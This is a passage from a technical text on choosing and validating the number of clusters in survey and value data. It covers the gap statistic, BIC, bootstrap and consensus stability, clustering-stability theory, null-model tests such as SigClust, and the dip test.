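3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way and record log W*_k, where the star marks reference data.
4. Calculate Gap(k), the mean of log W*_k over the B datasets minus log W_k.
5. Calculate the error s_k, the standard deviation of log W*_k times √(1 + 1/B). The extra factor allows for the mean being an estimate from only B datasets.

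The rule then picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k+1) − s_(k+1). It stops adding groups once another one would raise the gap by no more than the simulation error.

Because of the logarithm, the gap compares the real and reference spreads as a ratio. A gap of 0.30 means that the real spread is 74 percent of the typical reference spread. Doubling the size of the box would add the same constant to every gap and leave the chosen k unchanged, so only the changes in the gap from one k to the next matter.

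The numbers in this table are invented.

| k | log W_k | Mean log W*_k | Gap(k) | s_k | Gap(k+1) − s_(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 4.32 | 0.27 | 0.04 | |

One group fails because 0.10 is less than 0.26. Two groups pass because 0.30 is more than 0.23, so the analyst chooses two. If Gap(2) had been 0.13, one group would have passed and the analyst would have reported no clusters.

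The rule can reject the slices that k-means makes of men's heights, which roughly follow a bell curve. Cutting a bell curve in half removes only 64 percent of its spread, compared with 75 percent for an evenly filled line. The gap therefore falls by about 0.37 between one group and two, and the rule stops at one.

### Two reference boxes

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed two ways to draw the box that bounds the random data. The first aligns the box with the original variables, so the random values for each question span its observed range. The second aligns it with the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

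The choice of box matters when questions are correlated. Suppose two questions correlate so strongly that respondents lie almost evenly along the diagonal of a square. Cutting the diagonal in half removes 75 percent of the spread, compared with only 37.5 percent for the full square. If the box is aligned with the questions, the gap therefore rises by 0.92 from one group to two, and the rule splits an unbroken line into groups. A box aligned with the components is as narrow as the data, so it avoids this error.

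Tibshirani and Walther repeated the simulations from the 2001 paper and added harder cases, with 50 data sets of each kind. The table gives the number of times each method found the correct k.

| Simulated data | Correct k | Gap, box along variables | Gap, box along components | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters, 10 dimensions | 1 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Three groups, 2 dimensions | 3 | 49 | 48 | 50 |
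| Four groups, 3 dimensions | 4 | 47 | 42 | 42 |
| Four groups, 10 dimensions | 4 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Four overlapping groups, 2 dimensions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Two long groups, far apart | 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Two long groups, close together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three groups, 1,000 dimensions | 3 | 8 | not run | 0 |

The gap statistic did well when groups were compact and separate. When groups were long and far apart, using a reference box aligned with the variables gave an estimate of three or more groups every time, for the reason shown in the diagonal example.

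The success on unclustered data is less impressive than it looks, because those data came from an evenly filled box, just like the reference data. *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) provides a better test, using single bell-shaped clouds in 2 and 20 dimensions. The original rule chose one group in all 100 data sets of each kind, with either reference box. But neither study tested a single cloud with skewed or correlated scores, which value surveys usually produce.

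### Where the gap statistic fails

The four overlapping groups had centres 2.5 standard deviations apart at the corners of a square. That is far enough for the underlying distribution to have four peaks, but the gap statistic gave one group in 99 of 100 attempts across the two reference boxes. It failed more strikingly on the two long groups that were close together. They were about eight standard deviations apart in their narrow direction, and a plot would show an obvious gap between them, but the box along the components still gave one group every time. Each group was so long that separating them removed just under half of the total spread, which is less than splitting the reference box in half removes.

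The gap statistic can also miss a small group. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated 1,530 cases in two groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The gap statistic found both groups only when the larger was less than about six times the size of the smaller. It missed a minority of one in nine, so it could miss a small but very distinct group in a survey.

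Mohajer and colleagues also note earlier findings that the method is unreliable for data from exponential distributions, where most scores pile up at one end, with a long tail toward the other. Data with many dimensions cause a different problem. In one of their simulations with 100 variables, the gap kept rising with k, so no number of groups met the condition.

Survey answers cause another problem because the reference box contains values between the answer options. Suppose 2,000 people answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally common. Splitting the people by one question removes 10 percent of the spread, while halving a ten-dimensional box removes 7.5 percent. The gap therefore rises by 0.027 from one group to two, which is several times the simulation error for a sample of that size, so the rule finds groups that don't exist. Drawing the reference data only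 from the answer options would avoid this.

### The rule depends on the software

Writing "we used the gap statistic" does not fully describe how someone chose k, because programs differ in the rules they use. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for R's standard function, lists five rules for reading the gaps. The default rule picks the smallest k whose gap is within one standard error of the first local peak, which is similar but not identical to the 2001 rule. The function also sums unsquared distances by default, whereas the original method squares them. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, describes a rule that compares each gap with the next, as in the 2001 paper.

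The manual includes a made-up series of gaps for one to eight groups (2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 5 and 4), with standard errors. The 2001 rule and R's default both give three groups. Choosing the highest gap gives six, and choosing the smallest number of groups whose gap is within one standard error of the highest gives five.

Choosing the number of groups with the highest gap is particularly risky. On evenly spread points in two dimensions, Pérez-Reche found that the original rule correctly gave one group in 99 of 100 data sets, while taking the highest gap did so in only 11. Schubert reports that the gap statistic gave 14 or 21 groups for similar data, depending on the maximum number he allowed. The two results probably conflict because the rule or its implementation differed.

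The whole gap curve is more informative than the chosen number of groups, k. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era (2011)* applied the gap statistic to gene data with known classes. Most of the curves had a first peak at one group and another at or near the true number. Reporting only the chosen k would have hidden the later peak. Value data has no known classes that could show whether a later peak is real.

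### Criticisms and newer versions

Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *The Gap Statistic can be misleading*, placed points around the edges of two separate squares and got a gap of −0.40 for two groups. They conclude that a negative gap can wrongly suggest poor clustering. This is a fair warning against judging a single gap by its sign, but the original rule chooses the number of groups by comparing gaps. If the squares are one side-length apart and contain many points, the gaps computed from squared distances are about −0.47, −0.21 and −0.46 for one, two and three groups, so the rule correctly picks two even though all three gaps are negative.

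Merigo and colleagues recommend using the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the widths of neighbouring groups with the distance between their centres. Chicco, Campagner and colleagues (2025) had also found these two scores more informative than the gap statistic, in a comparison based on two convex clusters. Neither score can return one group, so a researcher can't use them to find out whether the data contain separate groups at all. The advice may still be good for judging groups already known to exist.

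Mohajer and colleagues suggest dropping the logarithm and comparing W_k directly. Any k that satisfies the original condition also satisfies theirs, so their version never picks more groups than the original. It can give an answer in high-dimensional data where the original gap keeps rising. However, it misses overlapping groups more often, and in their simulation of unequal groups it failed once the larger group was about twice the size of the smaller.

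Pérez-Reche returns to the elbow but tests it. For each k, his statistic divides the last drop in spread by the next one and subtracts 1, giving

(W_(k−1) − W_k) / (W_k − W_(k+1)) − 1.

He then checks how often reference data produce a bend at least as sharp. Several values of k can pass this test, which suits data with small groups inside larger ones. In one example with three groups, two of them overlapping, the Calinski–Harabasz index gave nine groups, the silhouette gave two and the original gap rule gave one. When the reference data were drawn from a box aligned with the variables, both two and three groups passed the new test.

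Testing many values of k creates more chances for error. On evenly spread points in two dimensions, the test falsely found groups in 22 of 100 data sets when it judged each k separately, and in 3 of 100 after a correction for multiple tests. The alignment of the reference box still affects the results. On data with three groups in five dimensions, the test with hierarchical clustering also flagged two groups in 49 of 100 data sets when the box was aligned with the variables, and in 2 of 100 when it was aligned with the components.

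*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) adds some randomness to the choice of which groups to join in a dendrogram. This gives a valid p-value for each join, even though the same data produced the tree. The procedure uses these p-values to choose k and limits the probability of choosing too many groups. In the paper's simulations, it outperformed ordinary hierarchical clustering with the gap statistic. The guarantee assumes that the noise is normally distributed, has the same variance on every variable and is uncorrelated between variables, which is rarely true of answers to related value questions.

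### BIC for mixture models

Mixture models offer another way to choose k, because they assign a probability to the data. Adding a group always lets the best-fitting model match the data at least as well, so analysts need a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where L is the likelihood (how probable the model makes the data), p is the number of quantities the model estimates and n is the number of cases. The analyst picks the model with the lowest BIC, though some software reverses the sign and picks the highest. Unlike the silhouette, BIC can favour one group.

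With ten values and no restrictions on the shape of the groups, each extra group adds 66 quantities to estimate, including its share of the population. For 1,000 respondents, an extra group must raise ln L by at least 228, or 0.23 per person, to lower the BIC. For the 41,293 Europeans whom Schmidt and colleagues studied, the required increase would be only 0.009 per person. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size, while the gain from a better fit grows in proportion to the sample size. In a large survey, adding a group can therefore lower the BIC even if the data depart only slightly from a bell shape.

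BIC can choose too many groups when scores are skewed. Suppose 1,000 people from a single population have scores that follow an exponential distribution. One bell curve fits badly because it is symmetric. Two bell curves, a narrow one over the crowded end and a wide one over the tail, raise ln L by at least 160, when a rise of about 10 would be enough to offset BIC's penalty. BIC will therefore choose two or more groups, even though the scores have only one peak. The extra bell curve helps describe the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't represent a type of person.

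Answers about widely shared values are often skewed, with most people near the top of the scale and a tail of people who care less. A mixture model with bell-shaped groups may split this single distribution into an "enthusiastic" group and a "moderate" group. A fairer comparison would include a one-group model that allows for skew. If that model has a lower BIC than the two-group model, the comparison provides no evidence for two types.

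## Bootstrap stability and what it can show

After choosing a number of groups, an analyst usually checks whether slightly different data would produce the same groups. A second survey is expensive, so analysts imitate one with the bootstrap. If the original table has 1,000 respondents, software draws 1,000 from it at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some respondents appear more than once in the new table, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The analyst clusters the new table, compares the groups with the original ones, and repeats the whole process many times.

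### Stability of individual clusters

One grouping can contain both very stable and very unstable clusters, as Hennig noted in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007). His procedure therefore scores each cluster separately.

1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and cluster it in the same way.
3. Reduce each original cluster to the members that are in the bootstrap sample.
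4. Compare the reduced cluster with every new cluster by Jaccard overlap (1 minus the Jaccard distance) and record the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 100 times, and average the recorded values for each original cluster.

Suppose ten respondents form two original clusters, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. A bootstrap sample leaves out respondents 3 and 8, and clustering it gives {1, 2, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 9, 10}. Without respondent 3, the first original cluster is {1, 2, 4, 5}. It shares three members with the first new cluster, and the two clusters contain four different people in total, so their overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. Its overlap with the second new cluster is only 1/8, so the procedure keeps the higher value, 0.75. Without respondent 8, the other original cluster is {6, 7, 9, 10}. Its highest overlap is 4/5, or 0.80, with the second new cluster.

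The usual thresholds come from R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's own software. A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. An average between 0.6 and 0.75 may indicate a pattern in the data, but which cases belong to it is doubtful. Below 0.6, analysts should not trust the cluster. In a single run, a value of 0.5 or less means that the cluster has dissolved. Hennig (2008) developed some theory for this last cutoff in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, while the other thresholds are rules of thumb. The 0.5 cutoff is also convenient because a cluster that splits into equal halves has an overlap of exactly 0.5 with each, and no two separate groups can both have an overlap above 0.5 with the same cluster.

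A very large cluster easily passes these stability thresholds. If a cluster contains 90 percent of the cases and the next run puts every case into one group, the overlap is still 0.9. The manual also warns that inflexible clustering methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. For example, with 1,000 men, each of the three height slices should have an average overlap above 0.9, which counts as highly stable.

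### Support for the branches of a dendrogram

To bootstrap a tree, the analyst resamples the data many times, builds a new tree from each sample, and counts how often exactly the same branch appears. Felsenstein introduced this count in 1985 for evolutionary trees. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the output of language models, reports support of 81.2 percent for a branch with French, Italian and Dutch, and 40.5 percent for one with Spanish and Portuguese.

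Exact matching is much stricter than Jaccard overlap. If each of ten countries in a branch independently had a 5 percent chance of being placed elsewhere, the full branch would appear in only 60 percent of the trees, while its average overlap would be about 0.95. Low support for a large branch may therefore mean only that one or two members move between branches.

The R package pvclust reports two figures for each branch. The bootstrap probability (BP) is the share of bootstrap samples in which the branch appears, and the approximately unbiased value (AU) corrects a bias in BP. If every possible data set is a point in space, the data sets that produce a given branch fill one region, and the bootstrap samples scatter around the real data. When that region is narrow, many samples land outside it even if the data support the branch well, so BP is too low.

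Software can estimate the curve of the region's boundary by changing the size of the bootstrap samples. According to R Documentation's *Calculating P-values for Hierchical Clustering*, pvclust uses ten sizes by default, from half the original number of observations to 1.4 times that number. It then finds the two numbers, v and c, that best fit the counts to

BP at relative size r = 1 − Φ(v√r + c/√r),

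where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Here v reflects the distance from the data to the boundary and c reflects how strongly the boundary curves. At the original size, BP is 1 − Φ(v + c), and AU is 1 − Φ(v − c).

The difference can be large. Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira cluster lung tissue samples by gene activity in *An R package for hierarchical clustering with p-values*. One branch has a v of 0.67 and a c of 1.17. It appears in 3 percent of the resampled trees, but its AU is 0.69, which is still well short of the 0.95 at which users normally reject the hypothesis that a cluster does not exist.

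AU values also need many resamples. With 1,000 resamples at each size, another branch in the lung data had an AU of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.73, which is too large to be useful for a value between 0 and 1. With 10,000, the AU was above 0.999.

Clusters "exist" here only in a narrow sense. Terada and Shimodaira (2017), in *Selective inference for the problem of regions via multiscale bootstrap*, define a true cluster as one that would appear in the tree if the researchers could measure infinitely many genes. They add that such clusters might be "very poor representations of reality". They also identify a selection problem. The clustering selected the lung tree's 71 branches from more than 10²¹ possible groups of its 73 tissue samples, but AU treats each branch as if someone had chosen it before seeing the data. Their correction, a third p-value, gives much weaker support to many of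 the branches.

In a study of values, countries would replace the tissues and questions would replace the genes. The six people in the earlier example lie on a line with no natural break. If the distances between them came from an unlimited number of questions, average linkage would still build the same tree every time, and every branch would have full support. A high AU shows that the branch would remain if more questions of the same kind were added, but it doesn't show whether a gap separates the branch's members from the rest.

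### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering, which Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003, applies the same idea to pairs of cases. The analyst repeatedly takes a random part of the data, often 80 percent, and clusters it into k groups. Among the runs that include both cases in a pair, the consensus rate is the share that put them in the same group. Perfectly stable groups give only rates of zero and one, which appear as solid blocks when the analyst draws the rates as a heat map. The analyst repeats this for several values of k and prefers the one with the cleanest blocks.

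Clean blocks also appear when there are no clusters. Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues (2014) simulated about 300 cases spread evenly over a disc and clustered 250 subsamples with k-means. The heat maps showed apparently stable groups when k was two, three or four. Data simulated from a single bell-shaped cloud with the correlations of real tumour data gave equally convincing blocks. To replace judgment by eye, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues proposed measuring the proportion of ambiguous pairs, those whose consensus rate is neither near 0 nor near 1.

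That score has its own bias, toward more groups. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, simulated data from one group and found that the proportion of ambiguous pairs fell steadily as k rose, so the score was lowest at ten groups, the most they allowed. This is probably because most pairs land apart in every run when there are many groups, and a pair that is always apart counts as unambiguous.

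Their remedy is to compare the score at each k with scores from simulated single-group data that have the same correlations as the real data. They applied it to seven published groupings of patients or tumours. A division of lupus patients into seven types (lowest p = 0.15) and a division of breast cancers into seven (lowest p = 0.27) showed no significant structure. Neither originally came from consensus clustering. The other five data sets differed from a single bell-shaped group, including one of brain tumours for which the original four groups came out best (p = 0.0006). So the heat maps may have been right, but they could not have shown whether the groups were real.

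### What to resample

The bootstrap shows how much the clusters depend on whatever the analyst resampled. Everything else stays fixed, so a high stability score gives no information about errors from other sources.

| Resampled | Source of error tested | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents within each country | Which people the survey happened to reach | Choice of countries and questions |
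| Questions | Which questions the researchers happened to ask | Choice of people and countries |
| Countries | Which countries the survey happened to cover | Choice of people and questions |
| Wordings of a prompt | How researchers phrased a question to a language model | Choice of topics and models |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | Randomness in a model's answers | Wording, topics and models |

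Resampling respondents is often the easiest test for a grouping of countries to pass. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 1,000 respondents has a standard error of about 0.09. Country averages on questions such as the justifiability of divorce can differ by several points, so resampling respondents will barely change how far apart the countries are. A tree built on those averages can have nearly perfect bootstrap support and still change when researchers swap a few questions.

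Studies that use a bootstrap differ in what they resample. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026) builds a tree of 49 languages and tests its branches by resampling the audio files within each language. This shows whether the branches depend on the particular recordings, but not whether they depend on the choice of languages. *StereoTales* resamples the 236 harmful associations in its data and also keeps the languages fixed. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) resamples the cities themselves. Eleven of its 17 groups had an average overlap above 0.70, but only four of those also held up when the researchers changed the clustering method. A bootstrap uses the same distance measure and algorithm on every resample, so it can't detect whether a group depends on those choices.

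Resampling questions has a weakness too, because the bootstrap treats questions as independent draws from a larger pool, and questionnaires aren't written that way. If one topic dominates a questionnaire, it will also dominate most bootstrap samples, which will make the groups stable.

Countries are not independent draws either. Denmark, Norway and Sweden share a religious history, closely related languages and centuries of contact, so three similar profiles from them provide less evidence than three independent observations would. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton. Surveys also don't draw countries at random from a larger population, and a survey that covers most of the world leaves few others to sample.

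The same problem is worse with related language models. Suppose a study compares 20 models, eight of which are versions of one base model and give nearly identical answers. More than 99.8 percent of bootstrap samples will contain at least two of the eight, which will again sit close together. The cluster will look highly stable, but this shows only that near-copies resemble each other. Resampling whole families of models, or whole regions of the world, is a fairer test of a claim about general types. Each sample then includes either all of a single-family cluster or none of it, and the analyst has no evidence that the type exists beyond that family.

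### What stability means with unlimited data

Early proponents of these methods argued that real groups should reappear in a second sample. *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* turned this into a rule for choosing k, the number of groups, by picking the value that reproduces best. The intuition is that the algorithm has to split a real cluster when k is too large and merge two when k is too small, and which clusters it splits or merges depends on chance.

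Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this intuition fails for large samples. Their result covers algorithms that search for the grouping with the lowest value of an objective function, such as the sum of squared distances to the centres in k-means. As the sample grows, the value for each grouping approaches its value in the whole population. If one grouping has the lowest value in the population, any two large samples will produce groupings very close to it, and the algorithm is stable. If several groupings tie for the lowest value because the population is symmetric, random differences between samples determine which one the algorithm picks, and the algorithm is unstable. Stability therefore does not depend on the number of real clusters. A follow-up, Ben-David, Pál and Simon's *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, gave a complete account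 of k-means stability based on the number of optimal solutions.

In one of the 2006 examples, the data plainly form two groups, evenly filling two stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with nothing in between. If k is three, k-means has to split one of the stretches. Since they are identical, it splits either one, so the result is unstable, as the intuition predicts. But real data are rarely perfectly symmetric. If the right-hand stretch contains slightly more of the cases, splitting it gives a lower within-cluster sum of squares. With enough data, k-means will then split it every time, and three groups become stable.

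Data without any clusters behave the same way. On an evenly filled line, the best division into k groups is always k equal pieces, so k-means is stable for every k. For an example in two dimensions, suppose respondents form a single bell-shaped cloud three times as wide in one direction as in the other. Cutting it across the long direction removes nine times as much spread as cutting it lengthwise, so k-means with two groups always makes nearly the same cut through the densest part of the cloud. Halves from two fresh samples of 1,000 people would have an average overlap of about 0.95. If the cloud were perfectly round, every direction would be equally good, and the average would drop to about 0.6. Neither cloud has clusters, so the difference in stability comes entirely from their shapes.

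When answers to survey questions are correlated, the respondents form an elongated cloud of data points. If religious respondents also tend to be stricter about divorce, abortion and obedience, for example, k-means will reliably split the cloud into "traditional" and "liberal" halves, whether or not there is a gap between them.

### The reply from finite samples

In *Clustering stability*, an overview of this theory, von Luxburg (2010) calls the interpretation of the 2006 theorem "distressing" but argues that it is largely an artefact of assuming unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best solution.

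If we split a bell curve in half with k-means, a bootstrap sample typically moves the cut past about 5 percent of the cases when there are 100, 1.7 percent when there are 1,000 and 0.5 percent when there are 10,000. These figures shrink towards zero, as the theorem requires, but in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so multiplying them by that root gives a constant. Shamir and Tishby proved that such a constant exists for k-means under fairly general conditions and usually differs from one k to another. It tends to be large when the borders between clusters run through crowded regions, because a small shift then moves many cases into another cluster, and it is zero when they run through empty space. The amount of instability in a limited sample can therefore indicate whether there are gaps between clusters, even when every k is stable in the limit.

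High instability implies that many cases lie close to the borders between clusters, but stability doesn't prove that few do. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the share of cases close to the borders limits how unstable a grouping can be. They also constructed stable groupings whose borders run through dense regions. Von Luxburg considers those examples artificial and expects stable groupings to have sparse borders in most real data, though nobody has proved this.

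Her second argument concerns the random starts of ordinary k-means. With two well-separated bell-shaped groups and k set to three, the algorithm splits the first group in about half the runs and the second in the rest, depending on where the centres start. With k set to two and sensible starting points, it finds the two groups nearly every time. Setting k too high therefore does make the result unstable. Von Luxburg regards this as the strongest evidence for using stability with k-means, although the proof covers only this simple case. Analysts who keep only the best of many runs remove much of this signal.

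She ends cautiously optimistic about k-means when there are a few round, well-separated clusters. The gap statistic also does well in those conditions, but they are probably uncommon in value data. She notes that measured instability tends to rise with k even in data without clusters, so raw scores for different k are not comparable. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, call stability necessary but not sufficient, since very simple groupings are often stable without being informative. Their software also tests whether groups learned from one part of the data predict the groups found in the rest, but the three slices of the height curve would pass that test too.

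Both sides can agree that instability counts heavily against a grouping. If a fresh sample would put a third of the respondents into different types, nobody can say who belongs to which type, and any description of the types partly describes one sample. But instability is evidence against that grouping, not against clusters in general. For example, three equally spaced, equally large groups give unstable results when k is two, because any pair can merge, but they are perfectly distinct when k is three.

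High stability supports a grouping only to the extent that a continuum would have been less stable, and that difference depends on the sample size. In a survey of 40,000 people, even the three slices of a bell curve would have a stability of about 0.99.

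## Comparing the data with data that have no clusters

A silhouette of 0.55 or a stability of 0.99 means little until we know what the same analysis would give on data without clusters. A null model simulates tables that resemble the real one in chosen respects but contain no groups. If the real data look no more clustered than the simulated tables, the analyst has no evidence of clusters. If the real data look more clustered, they differ from the null model in some way, but not necessarily by having clusters.

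### The general recipe

The same procedure works with almost any clustering method and any null model. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* (2015) describes its general form.

1. Choose a statistic that measures how clustered a table is, such as the average silhouette.
2. Fit the null model to the real data, so that the simulated tables share, for example, its averages and correlations.
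3. Simulate many tables of the same size, usually between 100 and 1,000.
4. Run the whole analysis on each simulated table and record the statistic.
5. Report the share of simulated tables that look at least as clustered as the real one. This is the p-value.

Analysts most often leave out part of step 4. Suppose they try two to ten groups on the real data and report the number with the highest silhouette. If they then try only one number of groups, such as three, on each simulated table, the real data have nine chances at a high score and each simulated table has one. They need to repeat the full search on every simulated table, along with any standardising, factor analysis or removal of outliers they applied to the real data.

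### Null models from weak to strict

The weakest null model keeps the groups fixed and shuffles the labels of some outside category. For example, an analyst who has grouped countries by their values could compare the groups with each country's main religion, then reassign the religions at random many times and count how often the match is at least as good. A significant result shows that the groups are related to religion, but it gives no evidence that they are separate clusters. The three slices of the height curve would also match trouser sizes far better than chance, even though they are not separate clusters.

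Shuffling each column is a stronger test. The analyst shuffles the answers to each question among the respondents, using a new random order for each question. Each question keeps the same answers, but the correlations between questions disappear. *Comprehensive Cross-Population Analysis of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer* used this method on gene data to see whether clusters from different studies would still resemble each other after shuffling.

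Data from any continuum will look more clustered than this null model if the questions are correlated. For example, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single population with eight scores that all correlate at 0.30. In a large sample from this population, splitting the people in two with k-means leaves 75 percent of the total spread within the groups. After shuffling, the same split leaves 92 percent, so the original table looks far more clustered than any shuffled one even though it contains only one group.

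A single bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate Gaussian) with the same correlations as the real data avoids that error. In this example, k-means would also leave about 75 percent of the spread in tables simulated from the Gaussian, so the result would not be significant. But a Gaussian is continuous, so it doesn't reproduce the steps in survey answers. In the example of 2,000 people with ten unrelated yes-or-no answers, where the gap statistic was misleading, k-means leaves 90 percent of the spread in the data and about 93 percent in the matching Gaussian tables, so this test also finds clusters that don't exist. Column shuffling would have given the right answer here because it keeps the steps, so the order from weak to strict has exceptions.

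The strictest of the common null models keeps both the correlations between questions and the distribution of answers to each one. The analyst fits a factor model, which explains the correlations by a few underlying continuous attitudes, and uses it to draw continuous scores for simulated respondents. The analyst then cuts the scores for each question into answer options at the points that reproduce the real percentages. If 70 percent of real respondents call family "very important", the top 70 percent of simulated scores on that question become that answer. The simulated answers are as skewed and as coarse as the real ones, but the attitudes behind them vary continuously, without clusters.

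| Null model | What it keeps | What can beat it without clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outside labels | The groups and the sizes of the categories | Any continuum related to the category |
| Shuffled columns | The answers to each question | Correlated questions |
| One Gaussian cloud | Averages, spreads and correlations | Skewed or stepped answers |
| Factor model cut into answer options | Correlations, skew and steps | Curved relations between questions, or mixed response styles |

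The gap statistic compares the data with an evenly filled box that keeps only their range, so it belongs near the top of this table. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) offers a model for data that are skewed but not stepped. It smooths the data until they have a single peak, not necessarily bell-shaped, and compares the within-cluster spread of the real data with that of the single-peaked version.

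### SigClust and its extension to dendrograms

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, is the best-known test that uses a single Gaussian. Its statistic, the cluster index, is the share of the total spread that remains within the groups after k-means splits the data in two. A low index means two tight groups. The software simulates tables from a Gaussian fitted to the data, splits each in two, and counts how many have a lower index than the real data.

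Moving or rotating a cloud of points doesn't change the index, so the software needs only the cloud's variance along each of its principal directions. With 40 questions, that is 40 numbers instead of 820 variances and covariances. When there are more questions than respondents, even these variances are hard to estimate, so SigClust assumes a few large variances on top of low background noise. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) refines the estimates for this case.

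The test defines a single cluster as a single Gaussian, so evenly spread data may not count as one cluster, as *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) points out. On one question, the index is 0.36 for a bell curve and 0.25 for evenly spread answers. With only 100 respondents spread evenly, SigClust would usually report significant clustering. Even a slight departure from a bell shape is significant in a large survey, so it may be more useful to compare how well one Gaussian and a mixture fit, as *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) proposes.

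SigClust can also miss obvious groups. It is weak when one group is much smaller than the other, and *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) includes a case where it failed to confirm a split between outliers and the rest. On a single question, a minority of one in 20 would have to be about six standard deviations from the majority for the index to fall below a bell curve's. SigClust can also fail when the data vary more along other dimensions than along the one that separates the groups. The two camps in the earlier PCA example were ten standard deviations apart on one dimension but varied more on two others. K-means would cut across the widest dimension and leave 59 percent of the spread within the clusters, the same as in a single Gaussian, so SigClust would find nothing.

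Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, extend the test to dendrograms. They start at the top join and fit a Gaussian to all the cases below it. They simulate tables from that Gaussian, build a tree from each with the same linkage rule, and compare the real top join with the simulated ones. If the real join is significant, they move down to the next joins and repeat the test with only the cases below each one. They never test below a join that was not significant, because half of a Gaussian is not Gaussian and could give a significant but meaningless result.

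The threshold becomes stricter further down the tree. For a join with n of the N cases below it, the p-value must be less than 0.05 × (n − 1)/(N − 1), which keeps the chance of any false split in the tree at 5 percent. In the paper's illustration, 96 of 150 cases lie below the second join, so the threshold is 0.032. The p-value based on the heights of the joins was 0.020, and none of the 1,000 simulated tables had a cluster index as low as that of the real data.

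Kimes and colleagues tried the method on data with known groups. In one test, three groups of 50 points lay at the corners of a triangle in two dimensions. When the groups were four standard deviations apart, the version based on the cluster index found all three in 84 of 100 data sets. At five standard deviations, it found them in 99. They also tried the method on a mix of 300 tumour samples from three types of cancer. The top two joins were highly significant and roughly separated the three cancers, and none of the three branches split further.

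The bootstrap values from pvclust performed much worse than the new method in these simulations. With 1,000 variables and three groups placed 12 standard deviations apart in a triangle, the new method found all three groups every time and pvclust never did. Trees of countries are harder to test with either method. Kimes and colleagues didn't test joins with fewer than ten cases below them in their simulations, and many published branches of countries have fewer than ten.

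### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, checks for more than one peak without assuming a bell shape. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of respondents at or below each score. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the data's curve and the closest single-peak curve. If half the respondents have scores spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other half from 12 to 16, the dip is 0.17.

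A sample from a population with one peak also has a small dip by chance. The test therefore compares the observed dip with dips in samples from a uniform distribution, which *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes as the least favourable case for a single peak. This makes the test conservative with bell-shaped data. For example, it would not report clusters in men's heights, even though k-means can divide them into groups. It also has no power to detect groups that don't produce a second peak, such as two equal bell curves less than two standard deviations apart.

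Coarse answer scales can cause the opposite error, making the dip test reject a single peak when the data have no clusters. If people spread evenly over a ten-point scale, the cumulative curve jumps by 0.1 at each option. Any smooth curve must miss it by at least half a jump somewhere, so the dip is at least 0.05, which is more than enough to reject a single peak with 1,000 respondents. Analysts can avoid this by testing the sum of answers to many questions, or by simulating the null distribution with the same answer options.

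The test handles only one variable at a time, so the answers to a questionnaire must first be combined into one number per respondent. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) counts data as one-peaked if every weighted sum of the answers has one peak. It splits the respondents at random, runs k-means with two groups on one half, and draws a line through the two centres. It then tests the other half for a second peak along that line. Testing the same half would bias the result toward a second peak, because k-means picks the direction in which the groups look most separate. This method would still miss the two camps in the PCA example, since k-means would again choose the widest dimension.

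*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) instead applies the test to the distances between all pairs of cases. Well-separated groups produce a peak of short distances within groups and another of long distances between them. If the groups overlap, the two peaks can merge into one.

### Taxometric analysis

SigClust and the dip test each have only one kind of null model. Taxometric analysis, which the psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed, directly compares a single continuum with two classes of people. One of its methods sorts people by their answers to one question, divides them into slices, and calculates how strongly the answers to two other questions vary together in each slice.

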